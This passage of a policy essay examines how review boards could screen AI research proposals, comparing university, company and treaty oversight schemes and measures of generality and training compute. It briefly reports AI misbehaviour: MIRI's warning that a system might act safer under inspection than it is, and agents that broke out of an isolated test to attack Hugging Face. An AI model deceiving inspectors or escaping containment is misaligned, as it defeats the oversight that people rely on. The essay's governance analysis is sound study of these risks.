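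Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes beforehand and that some researchers applied for the grant because of the review. Nobody knows what the researchers on the other 12 projects thought. The unanimous willingness to return is also less impressive because the panel had turned nobody down. Most importantly, researchers can report that a review changed their plans, but not that it reduced harm. Finding out whether it did would require comparing reviewed projects with similar unreviewed ones and following both long enough to see what harm they did.

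The interviews give a better indication of how researchers might react to a stricter board. Eleven of the 16 interviewees agreed, to varying degrees, that the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal. Some engineers were reluctant. One wanted a high bar for rejection, such as immediate evidence of harm to people, and thought worry about what a technology might become was no reason to stop research. A board for general AI would act on that kind of worry, so it should expect more resistance than Stanford's panel has met.

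### Review inside companies

Stanford has no leverage over companies that fund themselves, but several of these have set up internal ethics boards. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, note that Microsoft's committee advises the company's leaders and that DeepMind's played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the 11 ethics board members resigned when the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

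Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's ethics board could judge whether a new research project breaks the company's principles, review publications, and perhaps delay or veto the release of a model. They note that such a board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. Members of Axon's board resigned in protest, which embarrassed the company but gave them less control than a veto would have.

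For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom described a review board at their organisation. Three of the eight boards had no decision-making power. One of these, the only board in the technology sector, reviewed documentation as products approached release. The two boards in finance covered every model, scaled their review to the risk and approved models by consensus. Finance already had strong controls on the models it uses, and the interviews suggest that boards work best when they build on existing controls. The interviewees were few and hand-picked, so the study cannot show how common these arrangements are, but the contrast is a bad sign for an industry with little tradition of outside control.

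The largest developers also have written safety policies. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three of these policies and found that all set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. All three companies intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. But a company can rewrite its own policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

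Law has begun to shape these policies, but mainly for finished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers its released models. In some cases it also covers models in internal use, for the risk that they get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. A proposal board would act earlier, before there was a model to test.

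### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case would bring review of company research closer to that point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to both the development and the deployment of AI systems, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. A developer could therefore have to present a safety case before starting or resuming a large training run.

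Yampolskiy and Fox's board must recognise danger in a proposal, whereas reviewers of a safety case would look for flaws in the developer's argument that the danger is acceptable. If the argument is poor, they can reject the project without proving that it would lead to general AI. Safety cases are weaker for unfinished models because they must rest largely on predictions and on tests of earlier models. If new abilities appear during training, the argument may no longer hold, so the developer would need to stop at agreed points and make the case again.

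Developers can interrupt this kind of work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on hold until 28 August. The company made that decision itself. If it had needed an accepted safety case to resume, outsiders with access to the case and its supporting evidence could have examined the company's reasons.

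Embedded evaluators might supply that access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to the idea. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators with good access could compare a written safety case with the training run and notice when a project changed direction. They would still depend on the company for access, and a company that can remove them at will has less to fear from an unfavourable finding.

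### Who could stop a project?

The arrangements differ in who decides, what they know when they decide, and what happens if they say no:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Information | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's committees (proposed) | Local panel, with a federal panel for riskier projects | Written application before work begins | Refusal of approval, if the law backs it |
| Stanford's review | HAI, on the panel's advice | Grant proposal and short statement | HAI can withhold its grant |
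| Company boards | Board or management, depending on the company | From documentation alone to every model | From none to full approval power |
| Safety case before training | Whoever must accept the case | Developer's argument, with tests of earlier models | Depends on whether the run needs acceptance |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | The company, unless it grants a veto | Internal evidence, as far as access allows | None without a veto or a regulator behind them |

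The people who know most about a frontier project work for the company that hopes to profit from it. Stanford's panel is more independent and sees projects early, but it reads only a few pages about each. A researcher who dislikes its advice can also look for funding elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects academic freedom, but it would be a loophole for a board meant to prevent extinction.

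For large training runs, the most promising arrangement probably combines several of these. The developer would write the safety case, embedded evaluators would check it against what they saw, and a public body with legal power would decide whether the run could go ahead. Jordan's federal committee could be that body if Congress gave it authority over private research and the committee added training runs to its levels of review. This arrangement would do little about a small team with a new learning method, because the team might not need a large run and might have no embedded evaluators. The board would then have to judge the team's work from a written proposal.

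## What counts as narrow and what counts as general

A board that uses written proposals to classify projects as narrow or general needs a test for generality. Yampolskiy and Fox did not supply one, but other researchers have proposed several. What a board would look for depends heavily on which test it adopts.

### Counting domains and switching between them

The simplest test is to count the domains in which a system works, but nobody has settled where one domain ends and the next begins. Mail sorting looks like a single domain, but it involves reading handwriting, recognising place names and correcting wrong postcodes. An applicant hoping to avoid restrictions could also present a very broad system as a tool for one domain, office work.

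Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, their five levels depend on both the number and the diversity of tasks a system masters. A system that can fill in fifty kinds of forms would then rank as less general than one with five unrelated skills. A board would still have to decide how different two tasks are.

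When a reader asked Yampolskiy in 2013 how he separated narrow systems from general ones, he answered that a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't learn to sort mail, no matter how many times someone demonstrates the job. An average person can be taught to be a cook, a driver or a babysitter, and Yampolskiy knew of no machine that could do the same.

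Transfer matters within a domain too. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

The transfer test depends on distinguishing redesign from teaching, which was easier for Deep Blue than it is for systems that learn. Engineers can often retrain a neural network for a new task with much the same code. If retraining counts as redesign, the trained network is narrow, but the learning method may be very general. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and video games, with separate training for each. A research board sees a proposal before any trained system exists, so it would mostly be judging methods.

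### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing domains by including every possible one. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it in a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
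- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
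- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they observe.

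Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The program takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns almost everywhere.

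Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because finding K would require running every shorter program and checking whether it gave the same description. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance (the halting problem), so the search might never end. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this among the definition's major limitations, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

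A board could not use even an exact score to separate narrow systems from general ones, because the formula sets no threshold for generality. The simple table-keeping program scores higher than Deep Blue, though neither could threaten anybody. The formula does suggest that a board should pay more attention to how a system learns than to its best performance.

### Levels and test scores

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) presents a grid for classifying systems in practice. The rows give the level of skill: emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). A further row holds software with no AI. The columns divide breadth into only two categories, narrow and general. Deep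 Blue is in the narrow column at the virtuoso level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for dividing systems only into narrow and general, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a third column, "broad", between them. The criticism is especially relevant to a review board, which needs fine distinctions of breadth more than of skill.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This definition is more flexible than the columns based on it, because the same system can count as general when the target is low and narrow when it is high.

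*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores systems in ten areas, worth ten points each, using tests adapted from human psychology. A system with 100 points is an AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
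| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earns at least three points in nine areas, at least seven points in four of those, and full marks in two. A board could call GPT-5 broad or fairly specialised, depending on the standard it set.

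Psychologists drew up the test's ten areas before anybody applied them to AI, so an applicant would find it hard to redraw them to suit a project. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that a system cannot pass by excelling only in the areas that favour it. But the test leaves out autonomous action, and it measures coverage of many areas rather than transfer to unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and they warn that the score does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate. A system could score poorly on hearing and memory while being an expert hacker.

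### Why the average is not enough

Adding up points can hide a complete failure in one area behind strength in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories. It gains nine points towards AGI for its speed, even though it cannot remember anything new between sessions.

An average score can hide the difference between a narrow system and a general one. Suppose a board tests two systems on ten tasks. One scores 100 on a single task and 0 on the other nine, while the other scores 10 on all ten. Both have a mean of 10, although the first is a specialist and the second is a weak generalist. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores lie from their mean, distinguishes them because it is 30 for the specialist and 0 for the generalist.

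Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the penalty for unevenness into the score by averaging over a range of means, from the ordinary mean to some stricter than the geometric mean. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. On Fourati's measure, the specialist in the example would get about 1.3 and the generalist would keep its 10. GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent.

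These figures depend partly on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its true geometric mean is zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. The ranking of the two models is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Difficulty complicates the picture further. A system that scores 10 on every task might solve the easiest tenth of the problems in each, or it might solve a scattering of easy and hard ones. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, count only the first pattern as fully general. They plot the share of problems that a system solves at each level of difficulty *h*. The area under this curve is the system's capability, Ψ. To find out how far its successes spread into the harder problems, they multiply each share by its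 difficulty, add up the results to get *M*, and calculate

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

*S* is the spread, and generality is 1/*S*. The spread is zero if the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. Now suppose that the problems in each of the ten tasks range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10:

| System | Mean score | Standard deviation | Geometric mean | Spread *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
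| Solves everything in one task, nothing in nine | 10 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Solves the easiest tenth of every task | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Solves a tenth of every task, regardless of difficulty | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

All three systems have a capability of 1. Standard deviation groups the last two together, but by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure, the erratic system is no more general than the specialist because neither solves easy problems reliably. In their example, two agents have equal average scores, but the one with more even scores is less general because it fails one kind of problem at every level of difficulty.

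The same result appeared with real programs. In a test of finding the missing letter in a series, two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet solved some difficult series but failed simple ones with other patterns. The programs had high capability, but most of the human participants were more general.

A board could use this measure on a team's earlier systems if someone had rated the difficulty of the test problems. It would help little with an untried method, which has no results to plot.

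### What makes a system hard to control?

Discussions of general AI often conflate four properties: breadth (the range of tasks a system can do), skill (how well it does them), autonomy (how far it acts without human direction), and the ability to improve itself. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, defines full AGI as a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond and learns efficiently. This definition combines at least the first three properties.

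A system can have one of these properties without the others. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) scores them separately and places "self-improving AI" below "baby AGI". The lower level requires a week of improvement in only one domain, while the higher level requires several domains.

Skill alone need not make a system hard to control. Deep Blue was better at chess than almost anybody alive, but it could only choose chess moves. What a system can do matters more than how well it does it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on three abilities in particular: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system with one of these abilities could be very dangerous and still be narrow.

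Breadth is harmless in a system that does many simple things badly, and it can even make a system easier to predict. If a system is fully general, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define it, and solves one problem, it will also solve every easier one. They hope engineers can use this to build safer general systems by limiting the systems' resources and therefore their capability.

MIRI argued almost the opposite in 2014. It said that owners of a general system have reasons to use it in more and more settings, so engineers cannot design a test that covers them all. MIRI also warned that a system able to model its programmers might choose actions that make it look safer under inspection than it is. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because predicting a general system requires knowing how difficult each problem is for it, and people often don't know this in a new setting.

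**Autonomy** affects control most directly, because it reduces people's chances to intervene. This is true even of narrow systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention automated trading, which contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", and automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank autonomy from level 0, where a system acts only as its user dictates, to level 5, where it works without oversight or control. They consider level 5 undesirable unless the system is well aligned, has limited capabilities and can affect only a contained environment. Morris and colleagues use a separate scale, and Jack Clark of Anthropic notes in his newsletter Import AI (2023) that they associate its top level with misaligned AI and concentrated power.

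Autonomy is linked to loss of control partly by definition, since nobody is directing an autonomous system. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous, but anyone can pick it up and switch it off. People lose control permanently only if the system is also skilled enough to stop them from regaining it.

**Self-improvement** can make a board's earlier assessment less reliable, because a system approved with modest skills might have acquired others a year later. The effect depends on what improves. A program that gets better at Go by playing against itself still only plays Go, but one that gets better at AI research could expand the range of tasks it can do.

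The hardest systems to control are therefore autonomous ones with enough skill in hacking, planning or persuasion to defeat the people trying to stop them. Broad systems are more likely to have those skills and are harder to test, but breadth is still only an indirect sign of danger. This is a problem for the 2012 version of the proposal, which restricts systems for generality alone. A board that followed it literally would restrict a weak general assistant but might clear an autonomous hacking agent as narrow.

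Autonomy is also hard to judge from a description of a model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model can behave as a very different kind of agent depending on its tools and surroundings. A language model that only answers questions has little direct effect on the world, but it has much more if somebody gives it a web browser, a bank account and permission to act. A board would need to know about these arrangements as well as the model, and the applicants may not have decided on them yet.

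### General-purpose models in 2026

Sotala and Yampolskiy called their split between narrow AI and AGI a simplification. It did little harm at the time, because existing systems were all fairly clearly narrow. General-purpose models now fill much of the range between a spellchecker and a system that can do everything a person can. The definition of AGI that Sotala and Yampolskiy use depends on level of performance and range of domains, which are both matters of degree, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough.

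A general-purpose language model already passes Yampolskiy's 2013 test, because a user can ask it to sort mail into categories they describe and then give it a chess problem without redesigning anything. By the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was only a little over halfway to AGI in 2025. A panel using the first test would restrict almost every leading model, while a panel using the second would have restricted none of the models they tested.

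People can disagree about how close a model is to AGI even when they start from the same test results. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent with the ordinary average and 24 per cent with the stricter one that Fourati prefers. Fourati supports the lower figure with results from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles a model solves is not the same as its distance from AGI.

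Some definitions of AGI allow for partial cases. *Keep the Future Human* uses "partial" AGI for systems that do most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy. It gives as a possible example an OpenAI model equipped with tools and supporting software, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. Reviewers who examined only a proposal for the model could underestimate the full system, and the same problem arises with systems assembled from narrow parts.

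Gary Marcus of New York University has put his name to two different definitions of AGI. The one he wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues rests on tests of mental abilities. His own from 2022, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. A system could do well on such tests and still be unreliable in ordinary work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. No single benchmark is likely to settle which systems count as general.

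The four properties describe general-purpose models more usefully than the label does. GPT-5 was already broad in 2025, with points in nine of the ten areas, and highly skilled in mathematics and in reading and writing, where it got full marks.

Those scores don't measure autonomy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence of it, because they attacked an outside company during a test that was supposed to isolate them. A board could take the attack seriously without first deciding whether the agents were AGI.

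GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories suggests that it could not improve itself by building up new skills through use. The test does not cover the other route to self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes this recursion as the likely origin of systems vastly more capable than people, so a board would need separate evidence about a model's ability to do AI research.

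General-purpose models also make ordinary projects harder to classify. A company that wants to sort mail in 2026 can build its product on a model that also writes software and answers medical questions. The purpose is as narrow as in Yampolskiy's example, but the underlying model is not. The board would ignore most of what the system can do if it classified the project by its purpose, but classifying by the underlying model would mean treating thousands of harmless applications as potentially general. The board would do better to examine the underlying model once, when its developer proposes to train it, and then check only whether each application adds new abilities, tools or autonomy.

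That approach would not require agreement about whether the model is AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car.

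## Criteria for judging a written proposal

Once a board has chosen a definition of generality, it needs questions to ask applicants. The seven criteria below draw on later rules and proposals, and on the properties that make a system hard to control.

| Criterion | What applicants would disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the model, amount of data, chips and running time, any existing model they start from | Broadly capable models have needed a lot of it |
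| Training data and outputs | Sources and subjects of the data, share of computer code, what the system produces | Broad data tends to produce broad abilities |
| Method | What is new about it, and what must change before it works in a second domain | A method that transfers could later produce general systems |
| Stated aim | Purpose, measure of success, plans for follow-up work | It indicates what the team will try to scale up |
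| Learning after release | What the system can learn or remember in use, and who checks the changes | An approved system may acquire new abilities |
| Autonomy and tools | Permissions, network access, points at which a person must approve an action | They affect how easily people can intervene |
| Use of AI to improve AI | Which research tasks AI systems do, and who approves the results | Progress may outrun the review |

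### Training compute and the EU threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is the easiest criterion to quantify, and the European Union already uses it. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify how wide the range must be, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

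The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It chose compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. For many large language models, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- **C** is the training compute in FLOP.
- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model.
- **D** is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text.

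The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a team proposes a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (10 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is just above the threshold. If the team cut the training text by a fifth, the estimate would fall to 9.6 × 10^22 and the model would be below the threshold, probably with much the same abilities. The Commission also allows an error of 30 per cent in the estimate, so the true figure for the original plan could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^23, which is on either side of the threshold. A board should be suspicious of proposals that come in slightly under any threshold it sets.

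A model's size alone also does not determine whether it exceeds the threshold. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on about eleven times as much text.

A panel would have had a manageable number of models to review at first. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

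The Commission first suggested 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison of the two versions in the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because several of its smaller reference models came from universities and research nonprofits, and it thought these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Act's definition also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before they put them on the market. Both choices make sense in a law about products, but a research board would need to look at the work they leave out.

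The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when necessary. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a compute threshold from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so. He presumably meant the Act's higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk". He expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and hundreds had already crossed 10^23 FLOP.

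### Training data and outputs

Some models take a great deal of compute to train and still do only one thing. The European Commission gives several examples:

| What the developer trains the model on or for | FLOP | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Text, but with few resulting abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
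| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Generating music with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No, because of its outputs | No, if it can do little else |
| Modelling the weather | 10^24 | No, because of its outputs | No, if it can do little else |

Language has a special place in the indicator because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

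The Commission accepts that the indicator can be wrong, so whether a model counts as general-purpose ultimately depends on what it can do. A model that meets the indicator is still not general-purpose if it lacks "significant generality", and a model that fails it may exceptionally be general enough to qualify. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that "significant generality" remains undefined.

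A board reading a proposal would have to predict the model's abilities from its training data. This works reasonably well for language models, since the Commission counts training on a broad range of text as evidence of generality. It works less well for systems that learn by playing against themselves or acting in a simulation, which may need almost no outside data. A dataset's description can also understate its breadth. "Medical literature", for example, includes statistics, chemistry, law and a good deal of ordinary reasoning.

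Applicants could easily evade this criterion by building on an existing model. A team that adapts a general language model to sort mail may need to train it only on mail, so its own dataset would look very narrow. The board would have to ask what the team started from. The Commission's method for the 10^25 threshold counts the compute behind any model weights that a developer reuses, but not the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another. A distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability, so a board should ask about parent models too.

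The answers would also be hard to check. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that methods for confirming which data went into a model need more work before inspectors could use them.

### Why small algorithmic projects escape a compute test

Suppose a small team tests a method meant to make training more efficient. It does a hundred runs, each training a model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text. One run takes 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, and all hundred take 1.2 × 10^20, less than an eight-hundredth of the EU threshold of 10^23. If the method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, any developer who adopts it can do with 10^23 FLOP what used to take 2 × 10^23.

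The compute estimate for the later, larger model would not include the team's experiments. The European Commission excludes exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, because such research improves the model only through what people learn.

Projects of this size matter a great deal. Scher cites his colleague Peter Barnett's estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed would take about three days to perform 10^21 operations and nearly ten months to perform 10^23. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

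Research that starts below a compute threshold may cross it later. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations have different benefits at different scales. Researchers must therefore eventually test an idea in a larger run to learn whether it will advance the most capable systems. That run is more likely to exceed the threshold, but by then the team already has the idea and may have published it.

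Better methods also weaken a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and to require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after a little more than four years, so it would go from prohibited to unmonitored under the same rules. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), accordingly provides for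 lowering the thresholds over time.

### Method and the treaty categories

To catch small projects, a board has to look at the method itself. Two drafts from people at MIRI list the kinds of research that they would restrict. One is a treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is the agreement by Scher and colleagues, who belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Both aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and both have an Article VIII on restricted research:

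| Kind of research | *Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement in the capabilities of frontier models or the efficiency of AI | Improvements that significantly advance general systems towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed |
| Decentralised training | All of it, along with methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow development outside monitored facilities or evade the compute limits |
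| Approaches other than machine learning | All of them | Only work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Making AI chips | Any advance | Any advance |
| Designing AI chips | More powerful or efficient designs | More powerful or efficient designs |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exception in the article | Allowed and encouraged if they do not advance general abilities |

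The book's categories are easier to apply to a written proposal. A reviewer can usually tell whether a team is working on a new training algorithm, and *Article II* of the treaty helps by listing what counts as a method, including model architectures, ways of selecting data and ways of dividing work among chips. But the categories also cover a lot of harmless research. Read literally, they would restrict work on a hand-written chess program, because it is an approach to AI other than machine learning.

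Scher and colleagues would exempt the chess program, but their wording requires reviewers to predict whether an improvement will be "significant" or "dramatic", and whether a project that starts with medical diagnosis will also advance general abilities.

Under both drafts, an international division would interpret the categories, change them as the field develops, and classify restricted research as either "controlled", which means monitored, or "banned". Unlike Yampolskiy's proposal, the drafts therefore allow for revision, but they also leave much of the work of defining the categories to another panel. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's treaty, is presented as an illustrative example by writers who say they are not policymakers, and Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should restrict. In the United States, restrictions on publishing AI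 research would also meet constitutional objections, as *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains.

For medium-sized training runs, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors allow only approved methods, for example those on a list. Inspectors would then only have to check the list, rather than make a forecast. A research board could use a similar list to speed up its review of proposals that use familiar methods. It could not use the list to judge new methods, because every new method would fail the check.

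The best evidence of a method's generality is probably an experiment on transfer. Applicants would try the method in a second, unrelated domain and report how much they had to change. They could also remove the parts that depend on knowledge of the original domain and see whether the rest still learns. If a handwriting system stops working without its built-in model of pen strokes, it is less likely to be a step towards general AI. A successful transfer would be informative, but a failure would be weaker evidence, because the applicants choose the second domain and have an incentive not to try hard. A board could have someone else run the test. It would still have to accept that the method might transfer only at a scale nobody has tried, and that the test requires doing a little of the research the board is supposed to screen.

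### Stated aim and intent

Applicants would state what they want to build, how they will measure success, and what they plan to do next if the project works. This is the easiest information a board could collect. If a team says it aims to build AGI, that is good evidence that it will try to generalise whatever it finds. A stated narrow aim is much weaker evidence that the work will stay narrow, because applicants may lie or fail to foresee what others will do with their results.

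Criminal law shows that institutions can judge intent. Someone who takes another person's coat from a restaurant is not stealing if they think it is their own. Whether a killing is murder also usually depends on the killer's state of mind. Courts cannot observe states of mind, so they infer them from what people did, said and wrote. A board could likewise compare a proposal with the team's job advertisements, its promises to investors and the chips it has ordered. If a mail-sorting company were hiring specialists in general reasoning, for example, the board would have reason to ask why.

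The comparison with criminal law fails because courts consider intent mainly to decide how much blame a person deserves for an act, while a board wants to prevent a result. A general system built by accident is as dangerous as one built on purpose. Courts also usually judge an act that has already happened, with witnesses and physical evidence. Attempt and conspiracy are closer parallels because the law can punish them before any harm occurs, but the prosecution still has to show that the accused meant to commit a crime, and researchers who sincerely expect a narrow result have no comparable intent.

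Under *Article II* of the book's treaty, AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended. Some drug laws similarly treat possession of more than a certain quantity as evidence of an intention to sell. For accidents, *Article IX* requires countries to set up secure channels for researchers to report discoveries that turn out to belong to a restricted category. Intent matters only in a note, which suggests that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

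A presumption based on compute limits does not cover projects below those limits. The panel should give any such project a full review if it admits to aiming for general AI, and should never clear one just because its stated aim is narrow. Ambitious teams would soon learn to describe their work modestly, but they would gain little by it if the panel still applied the other criteria.

A written aim also serves as a commitment. Scher discusses requiring organisations that work close to restricted research to register their plans in advance. He expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations, and concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. But registration also makes it harder for violators to claim that they misunderstood the rules. If a team registers a handwriting project and then trains a chatbot, an inspector can show that the team departed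 from its plan without proving what it intended from the start.

### Learning, autonomy and tools after approval

A board approves a system based on a written description, but the system may later change. Applicants would therefore say whether its parameters continue to change during use, whether it keeps memories between tasks, and who can inspect or reverse what it has learned.

A panel should ask whether a system can learn new kinds of task, since even a spam filter learns from new messages every day but still only filters spam. If the system can, its approval should expire after a fixed period or lapse when tests find a new ability.

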